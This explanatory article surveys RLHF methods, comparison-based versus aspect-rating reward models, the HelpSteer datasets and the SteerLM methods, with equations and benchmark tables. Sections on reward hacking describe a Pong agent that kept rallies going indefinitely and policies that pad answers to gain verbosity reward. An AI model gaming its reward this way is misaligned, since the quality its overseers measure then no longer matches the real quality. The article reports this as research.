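# Training language models on ratings of separate aspects of their answers

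## How comparisons train a language model, and what aspect ratings record instead

A language model gets its general ability from learning to predict the next word in a very large body of text. To turn it into a useful assistant, developers then tune it on judgements of its answers. Usually a person or a second language model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Alternatively, developers can have each answer scored by itself on several named aspects, such as correctness or verbosity, and derive the training signal from those ratings. Both approaches are forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and both use methods that researchers developed mainly for comparisons.

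### From comparisons to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper on the InstructGPT models, describes the pipeline that most later work follows. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers yield six and nine yield 36.

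OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model: a language model in which a layer with one numerical output takes the place of the layer that predicts words. For a prompt x and an answer y it returns a score r(x, y). Nobody supplies the correct score. Training has to find scores that would explain the choices people made, and the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests, links the two:

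$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here y_w is the answer that the rater preferred and y_l the other one. Equal scores give even odds. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, likened this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts who will win. The reward model's loss is the negative log-probability of the choices that raters actually made:

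$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

If the model already scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other answer, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If it scores the preferred answer 1 point lower, the pair adds 1.31, and the next training step moves the two scores towards the right order.

### Training the policy

The model under training is called the policy. It writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a brake, the policy soon drifts towards text unlike anything the raters saw, where the reward model's scores mean little. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref:

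$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. InstructGPT was trained toward this goal with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which takes small steps by clipping updates that would change an answer's probability too much at once. PPO also trains another network, the critic, to predict the expected reward, so that an answer gains probability only when its reward is higher than predicted.

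Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same comparisons can train the policy without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. For any reward r, the best policy is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then divided by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, the equation gives the reward in terms of the policy:

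$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison share the prompt, so Z(x) cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference of their rewards. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

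Each DPO step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected answer, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently has in the wrong order. The loss requires one preferred and one rejected answer, so anyone with aspect ratings must first turn them into pairs to use this form of DPO.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO, needs less memory because it has no critic, and that its leave-one-out version compares each sampled answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) keeps PPO's clipping but replaces the critic with a group of answers to the same prompt. The form used in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides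 the result by the group's standard deviation. *Back to Basics* (2024) found that, despite its simplicity, plain REINFORCE beat PPO by between 3.2% and 20.3% in win rate, depending on the dataset and the model.

### Why comparisons became the default

Before comparisons were used to train chatbots, Christiano and colleagues used them to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. They wanted to teach behaviour for which nobody could write down a reward. They said they chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to give consistent absolute scores. Raters watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose between them. To teach a backflip, the researchers made the comparisons themselves, and 900 of them were enough, in less than an hour.

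That was an observation from running the project, and the researchers did not measure how inconsistent human scores were. They did test how well a reward model learns from scores, using a program to supply each clip's true total reward and training the model to predict that number directly. Learning from comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, but neither method was consistently better on the Atari games. The researchers attributed the robot result to the widely varying scale of the rewards, which made the numbers hard to fit. Human ratings from 0 to 4 don't have that problem, so the result is weaker evidence against aspect ratings than it might seem.

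The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) likewise reports that human ratings are noisier than rankings because raters use the scale differently, favour its middle and react to the order in which answers appear. The survey also analysed HelpSteer3, a dataset with comparisons, scores and written comments. It found that the choice of winner alone provided most of the information needed to recover the raters' pooled preference, and that scores added only a little. This test favours the choice of winner because its target was also a preference, and the survey acknowledges that more specific goals need richer feedback.

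A second reason is that the Bradley–Terry and DPO losses use only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so asking raters to calibrate their scores across thousands of unrelated prompts looks like wasted effort. OpenAI's contractors did record more than rankings. They gave answers an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and marked eleven yes-or-no attributes, including whether the answer contained a made-up claim or gave harmful advice, but the reward model's loss used only the rankings.

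However, rating answers can take less work than comparing them. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *HelpSteer*, an NVIDIA dataset of aspect ratings, that the work of rating grows in proportion to the number of answers, while the number of possible pairs grows with its square. Nine answers require nine ratings, but they form thirty-six pairs to compare. The difference is this large only if raters judge every pair separately, which OpenAI's contractors avoided by ranking the whole set at once. The count also treats each HelpSteer rating as a single judgment, although it consists of five separate scores.

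### What the score leaves open

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so it does not determine the level of the scores. Suppose a reward model gives two answers to a cooking question 4 and 3, and two answers to a legal question 2 and 1. Subtracting 10 from both cooking scores makes them −6 and −7 but changes neither the predicted comparisons nor the loss. Rafailov and colleagues state the general rule that two reward functions differing only by a function of the prompt, f(x), predict identical comparisons and lead to the same best policy under the KL penalty. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, likewise state that pairwise data identify only differences in reward.

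A Bradley–Terry score therefore doesn't show whether an answer is good in absolute terms, or whether the best answer to one prompt is better than the worst answer to another. OpenAI shifted its reward model's scores so that the sample answers its contractors wrote averaged zero, but adding the same number to every score doesn't change the differences between the prompts' offsets.

How much these offsets matter in training is debatable. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *HelpSteer2*, the successor to HelpSteer, that they make alignment harder because the loss ignores how they vary between prompts. This is compatible with the result from Rafailov's team, which concerns the best policy and not how training reaches it. PPO's critic has to learn each prompt's offset before it can distinguish a good answer from a prompt whose answers all score high. Leave-one-out REINFORCE and GRPO compare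 answers to the same prompt, so the offset cancels out. The objection is stronger when someone uses the scores across prompts, for instance to keep only the training examples that score above a fixed threshold.

A regression reward model has no free offset, because it learns to predict the ratings themselves, usually by minimising the squared error. Adding 10 to its output for one prompt would make its predictions wrong. NVIDIA's models of this kind return five numbers for each answer, one per aspect. A 3 means the same thing on every prompt only if the raters used the scale consistently, and defenders of comparisons doubt that they do.

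### Ten ratings and one bit

Each of the five HelpSteer aspects is scored from 0 to 4. Helpfulness is the overall judgement. Correctness means that the answer includes all the pertinent facts and no errors, and coherence means that it is clear and consistent. Complexity is the depth of expertise needed to write the answer, and verbosity is the amount of detail in it. A high score on complexity or verbosity does not necessarily mean that the answer is better.

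In an invented example, a user asks why bread dough needs time to rise. Answer A explains it in three accurate sentences. Answer B takes four paragraphs and explains more of the chemistry, but gets one temperature wrong. A rater finds them equally helpful and gives them the scores below, shown with two possible sets of weights.

| Aspect | Answer A | Answer B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
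| Helpfulness | 3 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 4 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Verbosity | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |

Reinforcement learning needs one number per answer, so someone has to choose an aggregation, a rule that combines the five scores. The simplest is a weighted sum. The first set of weights comes from Wang and colleagues, who used it in training with HelpSteer2, and it gives A 6.95 and B 6.15. The second set adds some credit for detail, as the maker of a tutoring product might want. A then gets 7.45 and B gets 7.65, and the order has reversed. Helpfulness and coherence play no part in this, because the answers tie on both. In general

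$$R(A) - R(B) = w_{\text{correctness}} - w_{\text{complexity}} - 2\,w_{\text{verbosity}}$$

and A wins whenever the weight on correctness exceeds the weight on complexity plus twice the weight on verbosity.

Suppose the rater had only compared the two answers and picked A. The dataset would hold a single bit, recording that A beat B. If we assume the rater was applying a weighted sum, we can infer that the expression above was probably positive, but nothing else about the weights. The dataset also would not show that the answers differed in accuracy and length, or that B's fault was a wrong fact rather than a muddled explanation.

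Even that bit can be lost. To run DPO on HelpSteer2, Wang's team chose the answer with the higher helpfulness score as the winner and discarded every pair with equal scores, which left 7,221 of roughly 10,100 training pairs. This rule would also have removed the bread-dough pair, along with its difference in correctness.

The ten ratings don't determine which answer is better. Unlike a comparison, which records only the rater's verdict, they record some of the reasons behind it, but not how to weigh those reasons against each other. A developer who trains on ratings must therefore choose the weights, learn them from comparisons, or search for the ones that do best on a test. Wang's team searched, and settled on the weights that best separated good answers from bad on the prompts of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

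### Agreement, halo and reward hacking

Ratings are of use only if different people would give roughly the same ones. The usual measure of this is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the raw rate of agreement for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two people agree on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and would agree on 50 by chance, kappa is 0.6. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, but if they would agree on half by chance, their kappa is only about 0.45.

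On a scale from 0 to 4, the size of a disagreement also matters. Quadratic weighting counts each disagreement as the square of the gap between the two scores, so a 0 against a 4 counts sixteen times as much as a 0 against a 1. HelpSteer2 uses this version of kappa for that reason. When nearly every answer deserves the same score, chance agreement is already high, and a few small disagreements can lower kappa sharply. A low kappa can therefore mean either that the raters were careless or that the answers hardly differed.

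Raters can agree closely with one another and still show a separate problem called halo, in which their overall impression of an answer pulls its scores on different aspects together. A rater who likes an answer marks it up on everything. When halo is strong, five ratings contain little more information than one. A high correlation between aspects is a warning sign, and in HelpSteer2 helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.943. Correlation alone cannot prove halo, however, because a wrong answer really is less helpful. Wang and colleagues explain the figure by noting that almost all the answers were coherent, so they differed mainly in factual accuracy. Verbosity correlates with helpfulness at only 0.06, so raters were not marking up every aspect together.

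Reward hacking is when the policy raises the measured reward without raising, or while lowering, the quality that the reward stands for. Christiano and colleagues ran into it when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. The reward model captured part of what mattered in Pong, and the agent learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. For chatbots, the familiar example is length. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, a reward model can learn to reward length itself. NVIDIA's researchers built HelpSteer partly to stop this by giving verbosity its own score.

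A separate verbosity score makes the problem visible but does not remove it. Under the second set of weights above, a policy that pads its answers until verbosity rises from 1 to 4 earns 1.5 points, nearly as much as it would earn for raising correctness by two points. Setting the verbosity weight to zero removes this direct reward for length, but it does not correct any preference for longer answers reflected in the helpfulness ratings.

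### RewardBench and its successors

Several of the older results on aspect ratings are scores on *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). It has 2,985 prompts, each with two answers, one known to be better than the other. The prompts fall into four sections: ordinary chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning, which covers mathematics and code. A reward model passes an item if it scores the better answer higher, so guessing gives 50%. A fifth section, from older preference datasets, counts at half weight in the original overall score. Some later papers leave it out, so two published totals for the same model can differ.

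The best models have since come close to the maximum score. In the results that Wu and colleagues collected in March 2026, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scores 95.1. The same model scores 76.5 on the successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,865 prompts in six domains. Most of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. In five of the domains, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. The sixth domain contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and its scoring penalises strong preferences among them.

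No single test has become standard. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports results on RewardBench 2, where its best version scores 85.0, as well as on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors and bias towards polished style, and JudgeBench, which tests objective judgement on hard tasks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists further variants for long documents and for the preferences of individual users. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) still reports results on the original RewardBench, alongside RM-Bench.

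A high score on any of these benchmarks doesn't reliably predict how well a reward model will work in training. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlated with how well a reward model picks the best of several finished answers. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy could do significantly worse when the reward model came from a different model family, regardless of the reward model's score. RewardBench and RewardBench 2 also check only how a model scores answers to the same prompt, so a regression reward model gets no credit for scoring separate aspects accurately or for giving scores that mean the same thing across prompts. For any model that uses the HelpSteer2 weights, a RewardBench score also partly measures performance on the data used to set those weights.

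## HelpSteer2: people rate five qualities of each answer

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, released in June 2024, contains 10,681 prompts with two answers each. People rated every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. NVIDIA also published its rating guidelines, the agreement between raters at three stages, and results for several policies trained with the ratings, so readers can follow the ratings from collection to their use in trained models.

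### Collecting the ratings

More than 95% of the prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues kept only the users' messages. They removed prompts that contained code or were not in English, because they could not expect their raters to judge the answers. They sorted the remaining prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly across them, with extra weight on the most complex prompts. The two answers to a prompt always come from different sources. Most come from NVIDIA's own models of several sizes and generations, 7.9% come from the open model Mixtral, and people wrote 5.9%.

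In the original HelpSteer of 2023, only one person rated each answer, so the data could not show whether raters agreed. For HelpSteer2, at least three people rated each answer, and two more rated it if the first three's helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Answers had 3.41 raters on average, which implies that about one in five needed the extra two. Each rater scored both answers to a prompt, one after the other, because Wang's team found that this produced better-calibrated scores. A rater who thought one answer much better than the other would score them far apart, so the ratings are not wholly independent of comparison, even though each score belongs to a single answer.

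The guidelines describe every level of every aspect. For correctness, the core of each description is:

| Score | Correctness |
|---|---|
| 4 | "completely correct and accurate to what is requested by the prompt" |
| 3 | "mostly accurate and correct with a small amount of missing information" |
| 2 | "a mix of correct and incorrect information" |
| 1 | "some correct elements but is mostly wrong or incomplete" |
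| 0 | "completely incorrect" |

Raters also ticked boxes for particular faults, such as missing key information, and recorded how confident they were in their correctness score.

In one worked example in the guidelines, the question is whether a paragraph about a pop song contains any religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" scores 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 on complexity and verbosity. A full sentence with the same meaning also scores 4 on correctness and coherence, but 3 on helpfulness and 2 on verbosity. Raters are supposed to judge length against what the question needs, so two answers of equal length can receive different verbosity scores. In another example, an answer that gives a tainted soul as the cause of eczema scores 0 on correctness but 3 on coherence.

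### How closely the raters agreed

Wang and colleagues report quadratic-weighted kappa for each aspect at three points in the project.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| Final dataset | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

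Part of this rise comes from choosing which ratings to keep. The middle row reflects several changes NVIDIA and its contractor, Scale AI, made: they clarified the guidelines, removed raters who consistently disagreed with others, and kept only the three closest ratings when an answer had more than three. Suppose three people rate an answer's helpfulness 4, 3 and 1, and two extra raters give it 4 and 0. Keeping only the three closest ratings (4, 4 and 3) raises the average from 2.4 to 3.7 and hides how widely the five people disagreed.

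For the final dataset, the team dropped every prompt where raters' helpfulness scores for either answer still differed by more than two points. This removed about 10% of the samples and accounts for 0.085 of the total 0.326 rise in helpfulness kappa, or roughly a quarter. The team did not measure the effects of clearer guidelines and selection separately, so the other 0.241 cannot be divided between them. The last filter raised agreement on correctness almost as much as on helpfulness, but it raised agreement on complexity and verbosity by only about 0.01 each.

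About half of the annotations were thrown away across all stages. The released dataset is based on about 320,000 scores (21,362 answers, each scored by three raters on five aspects), so the raters must have produced roughly twice that many.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the individual ratings, including the disputed items. They inferred each rater's preference by subtracting one answer's helpfulness score from the other's. In 24% of the pairs, raters disagreed about which answer was better, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. Kappa for the score differences was 0.389, which is not directly comparable with 0.791 because subtracting scores combines their errors.

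Wang's team also looked for the causes of disagreement in a sample of disputed pairs, allowing more than one cause per pair. Verbosity played a part in 44% of them, formatting in 32%, and errors in the answers in 24%. Many of the disputes were therefore about taste, and discarding them removes real differences between people along with careless ratings. The team acknowledged this risk and chose the two-point threshold as a compromise. The kappa of 0.791 covers only the ratings left after filtering, so 0.465 is a more realistic expectation for a new project's first batch.

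The low figure for coherence has another cause: nearly all the answers deserved a similar score. Coherence averages 3.64 out of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.65, while the standard deviation for helpfulness is 1.27. Quadratic-weighted kappa can be written as

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared gap between raters}}{\text{mean squared gap expected by chance}}$$

and a rough calculation from these figures puts the typical gap between two raters at 0.7 to 0.9 points on both aspects. Raters were therefore about as far apart on helpfulness as on coherence, but on coherence there was much less real variation between answers to set against the noise. A reward model has correspondingly little to learn from the coherence scores.

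### Does a correlation of 0.943 reflect the answers or halo?

The correlations with helpfulness changed between the two datasets.

| Aspect | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

Wang and colleagues' explanation for correctness, that the answers differed mainly in accuracy, is plausible. But the guidelines also make correctness overlap with helpfulness. To score 4 on correctness, an answer must include every necessary detail and fully complete any task in the prompt. To score 4 on helpfulness, it must be completely in line with what the prompt asked for. Even raters with no halo effect would therefore give these two aspects similar scores.

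The agreement figures suggest that raters' individual judgements contribute too. If a rater's errors on helpfulness were unrelated to their errors on correctness, single ratings of the two aspects could correlate at no more than about 0.79, the level at which different raters agree on either one. Averaging three raters' scores reduces noise and raises this ceiling to 3κ/(1 + 2κ), or about 0.92. The reported correlation is higher than either ceiling, which suggests that raters who scored an answer higher than their colleagues did on correctness tended to do the same on helpfulness. Halo would produce this pattern, but so would a rater who missed a factual error and, in good faith, scored both aspects too high. The margin over 0.92 is also small, and the calculation treats kappa as an exact measure of reliability, which it is not.

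Other human ratings show weaker correlations between aspects. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) analysed 776 rated conversations with AI models and found a correlation of 0.793 between response quality and task success. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), human scores for the coherence and consistency of summaries correlated at only 0.315. People can evidently distinguish some aspects, so the high correlation in HelpSteer2 is probably due in good part to the choice of these two aspects.

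An experiment could separate halo from real overlap. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses a suitable design on language models, adding a favourable or unfavourable description of an unrelated quality and checking whether the rating of the original quality changes. For HelpSteer2, the experiment could present raters with the same facts in a more or less polished style and check whether the correctness scores change. Two papers give reason to suspect that they would. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposed that people are more likely to believe a claim when it is stated confidently, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists as an established finding that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. A separate correctness score does not remove this bias, because it records how correct the answer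 seemed to the rater.

The near-zero correlation for verbosity is encouraging because it makes a reward model less likely to learn to treat length as a sign of quality. But correlation measures only straight-line relationships. If raters dislike answers that are too short or too long, the two effects can cancel out and leave the correlation near zero.

### Five outputs and a weighted sum

The regression reward model is simple. Wang and colleagues take a language model and read off its internal representation, h, at the token that ends the answer. One linear layer turns that list of numbers into five predicted ratings:

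$$\hat{s}(x,y) = W\,h(x,y) + b$$

Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted ratings ŝ and the human ratings s, averaged over the five aspects:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(\hat{s}_k(x,y) - s_k(x,y)\big)^2\right]$$

The team trained two such models for two passes through the data, one built on Llama 3 70B and the other on NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B. A weighted sum turns each model's five predictions into a single reward. The team searched for the weights using RewardBench and found a different set for each model. When training policies with the 70B model, the team left complexity and verbosity out of the sum.

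| Aspect | 70B, RewardBench | 340B, RewardBench | 70B, policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0 |

Helpfulness and correctness are so closely correlated that moving weight from one to the other barely changes the ranking of most answers, so these weights should not be read as a measure of how much each quality matters. The correlation may also explain why the helpfulness weight could fall by more than half between the two models while the correctness weight hardly changed. The weights are also the same for every prompt, whereas some other reward models, such as ArmoRM, vary them by prompt.

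NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) says that regression models with several outputs are better than pairwise models at separating real helpfulness from artefacts such as length, but it does not test this by training both kinds of model on the same answers. NVIDIA used the reward model to filter out synthetic conversations that scored below a fixed threshold, and to compare how helpful one model's answers were on two sets of prompts. Both uses require scores that are comparable across prompts, which Bradley–Terry training does not provide.

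Training with squared error does not teach a model when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller regression model on the overall scores, after combining the raters' scores for each answer. It predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between the two answers when the raters agreed on the winner, and 1.34 points when some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

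### What RewardBench shows about the data

The 340B model, Nemotron-4 340B Reward, scored 92.0 on RewardBench and led its leaderboard in June 2024. The 70B results are a better test of the dataset, because Wang's team trained the same base model on four datasets. These include HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and Open Assistant, which volunteers wrote and rated.

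| Training data for Llama 3 70B | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |

HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 use the same five aspects and the same scale, but the reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scores 22.7 points higher overall. Rating separate aspects is therefore not enough to produce a good reward model. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference either, because HelpSteer2 has fewer rated answers (21,362, compared with 37,120 in HelpSteer). The gain is confined to the harder sections. The model trained on HelpSteer does slightly better in ordinary chat, where the worse answer is easy to spot, but is not far above chance in safety and reasoning.

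The comparison shows that the quality of a ratings dataset matters a great deal, but not how much of that quality came from the additional raters, because NVIDIA also changed the prompts and the answers. HelpSteer's prompts were mostly business tasks, many with long reference texts, and a single 43-billion-parameter model wrote all the answers. HelpSteer2 has more varied prompts, and its answers come from stronger and more varied models and are three times as long. The additional raters may have helped too, since Wang's team found in early tests that agreement between raters was crucial for training.

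The table also cannot show that ratings are better than comparisons, because HH-RLHF differs from HelpSteer2 in its prompts, answers and raters as well as in the kind of judgement it records.

### SteerLM: asking the policy for a rating

With PPO or DPO, the five ratings have to become one number or one preferred answer before training. SteerLM avoids this by putting the ratings into the prompt. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, describe four steps:

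1. Train a model on human ratings to predict the ratings of any answer.
2. Use it to rate the answers in other datasets, including ones that people never rated.
3. Fine-tune the policy to write each answer when given the prompt together with that answer's ratings.
4. Ask the policy for top-quality answers, rate what it actually writes, and fine-tune it again on those answers with their predicted ratings.

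The third step uses ordinary next-word training, with the ratings a as additional input:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid a, x, y_{<t})\right]$$

When using the trained policy, the developer or user specifies the ratings they want. Poor answers are useful in training because they have low ratings, so the policy learns what to avoid when someone requests high ratings.

Dong and colleagues tested the parts of the method on 80 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, and reported each score as a percentage of ChatGPT 3.5's. Fine-tuning on Open Assistant without ratings reached 79.7%, and adding the human ratings raised this to 96.2%. Further training on only the best-rated answers gave 98.1%, and replacing the human ratings with predicted ones gave 102.7%. The researchers think the predictions smoothed out differences in strictness between raters. The fourth step added only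 0.5 points, and NVIDIA left it out when it trained on HelpSteer.

Some controls changed the answers more than others. In Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer experiments, raising the requested verbosity increased the average answer length from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the requested complexity increased the estimated school grade needed to read the answer only from 8.5 to 9.1.

### SteerLM 2.0

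A policy that is asked for a 4 may still write an answer that deserves a 2. SteerLM teaches it to imitate answers with a given label, but the loss in the third step does not check the ratings of the policy's own answers. SteerLM 2.0, which Wang's team introduced with HelpSteer2, adds this check. It starts from Bayes' rule:

$$P(y \mid a, x) = \frac{P(a \mid x, y)\,P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} P(a \mid x, y')\,P(y' \mid x)}$$

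Here P(y | x) is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model writes answer y, and P(a | x, y) is the probability that y would receive the requested ratings. The ideal policy favours answers for which both probabilities are high. Its formula has the same form as the exact solution behind DPO, with the logarithm of P(a | x, y) in place of the reward divided by β.

The methods differ in how they combine the ratings. A weighted sum always favours either more verbosity or less, depending on the sign of the weight, whereas a request for a verbosity of 2 makes both a 1 and a 3 less attractive. NVIDIA requested 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity.

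The sum over all possible answers is impossible to compute, so training works with samples:

1. The regression model predicts a number such as 3.4, not a probability. The team rescales it to a value r between 0 and 1 and places a Beta distribution with parameters 24r and 24(1 − r) around it. The share of the distribution that falls in the interval for each rating is the probability of that rating.
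2. The original SteerLM policy, Q′, writes ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts.
3. Each answer receives a weight, P(a | x, y)P(y | x) / Q′(y | a, x). Dividing by Q′ corrects for the fact that the answers came from Q′ and not from the ideal policy. The ten weights are then scaled to sum to one, giving w′.
4. The new policy, Q, starts as a copy of Q′. For each answer, the team divides its probability under Q by its probability under Q′, and scales these ratios to sum to one as well, giving b′. Training then follows the gradient

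$$\nabla L \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{10}(w'_i - b'_i)\,\nabla \log Q(y_i \mid a, x)$$

At the start, Q and Q′ are identical, so every b′ is 0.1. An answer with a weight of 0.3 becomes more likely, and one with a weight of 0.02 becomes less likely. The team ran the procedure twice, using the improved policy to generate the answers for the second round.

### Comparison with DPO and PPO

In the first comparison, in the HelpSteer paper, SteerLM scored 7.54 on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 marks from 1 to 10. PPO scored 7.21, and the better of two DPO models scored 6.98. However, the PPO and DPO models were trained on HH-RLHF or Open Assistant rather than the HelpSteer ratings, so SteerLM's higher score could be due to the method, the data or both.

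The HelpSteer2 experiments are fairer because every policy in the table below started from Llama 3 70B, and every method after plain fine-tuning used the HelpSteer2 ratings or the reward model trained on them. TruthfulQA tests whether a model gives true answers rather than common misconceptions. AlpacaEval contains mostly simple requests, and Arena Hard contains difficult ones, more than half of them about coding.

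| Method | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 | 128 |
| DPO, then a second round | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 | 656 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 | 32 |
| SteerLM 2.0 | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 | 1,184 |

Compute is measured in hours on a node of eight H100 chips, and the figures for DPO and PPO exclude the initial fine-tuning. The second round of DPO used pairs of new answers selected using the reward model.

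No method was best overall. SteerLM 2.0 scored highest on MT Bench, whose questions have many separate requirements, and Wang's team says that training on ten similar answers at once helps the policy learn which small differences matter. But the team also used MT Bench to choose which version of each model to keep, and SteerLM 2.0 scored below plain fine-tuning on the other three tests. DPO was strongest on TruthfulQA and Arena Hard, probably because the more helpful answer in HelpSteer2 is nearly always the more correct one. SteerLM 2.0 also used the most compute, although most of it went on text generation that the team had not optimised.

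### Whether SteerLM is still used

NVIDIA trained its main model, Nemotron-4 340B Instruct, with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a new method called reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), instead of requesting ratings in the prompt. The model was released in the same month as HelpSteer2. Like DPO, RPO compares two answers, but it trains the policy to match the size of the gap between their rewards, so a slightly worse answer is not pushed down as hard as a bad one. NVIDIA calculated those gaps with its reward model, so the aspect ratings were still part of the training.

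In an outside test, *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) also found a problem with SteerLM. The paper's version moved the model far from where it started and gave it a very high perplexity, a sign of unnatural text, while DPO did not. That version used different feedback and training data from NVIDIA's, so the original may not have this problem.

NVIDIA still included a SteerLM tutorial in version 24.12 of its user guide. In November 2026, *Steerable by Design* (2026) fine-tuned a small model in the style of SteerLM, putting a list of attributes and levels before each question, but only as a baseline for a different method of control. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) used the HelpSteer2 ratings to test whether a model can follow different combinations of preferences. NVIDIA itself moved towards collecting comparisons between answers. It released some for the HelpSteer2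 answers later in 2024, and then a new dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025).

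## HelpSteer2-Preference: the same answers rated and compared

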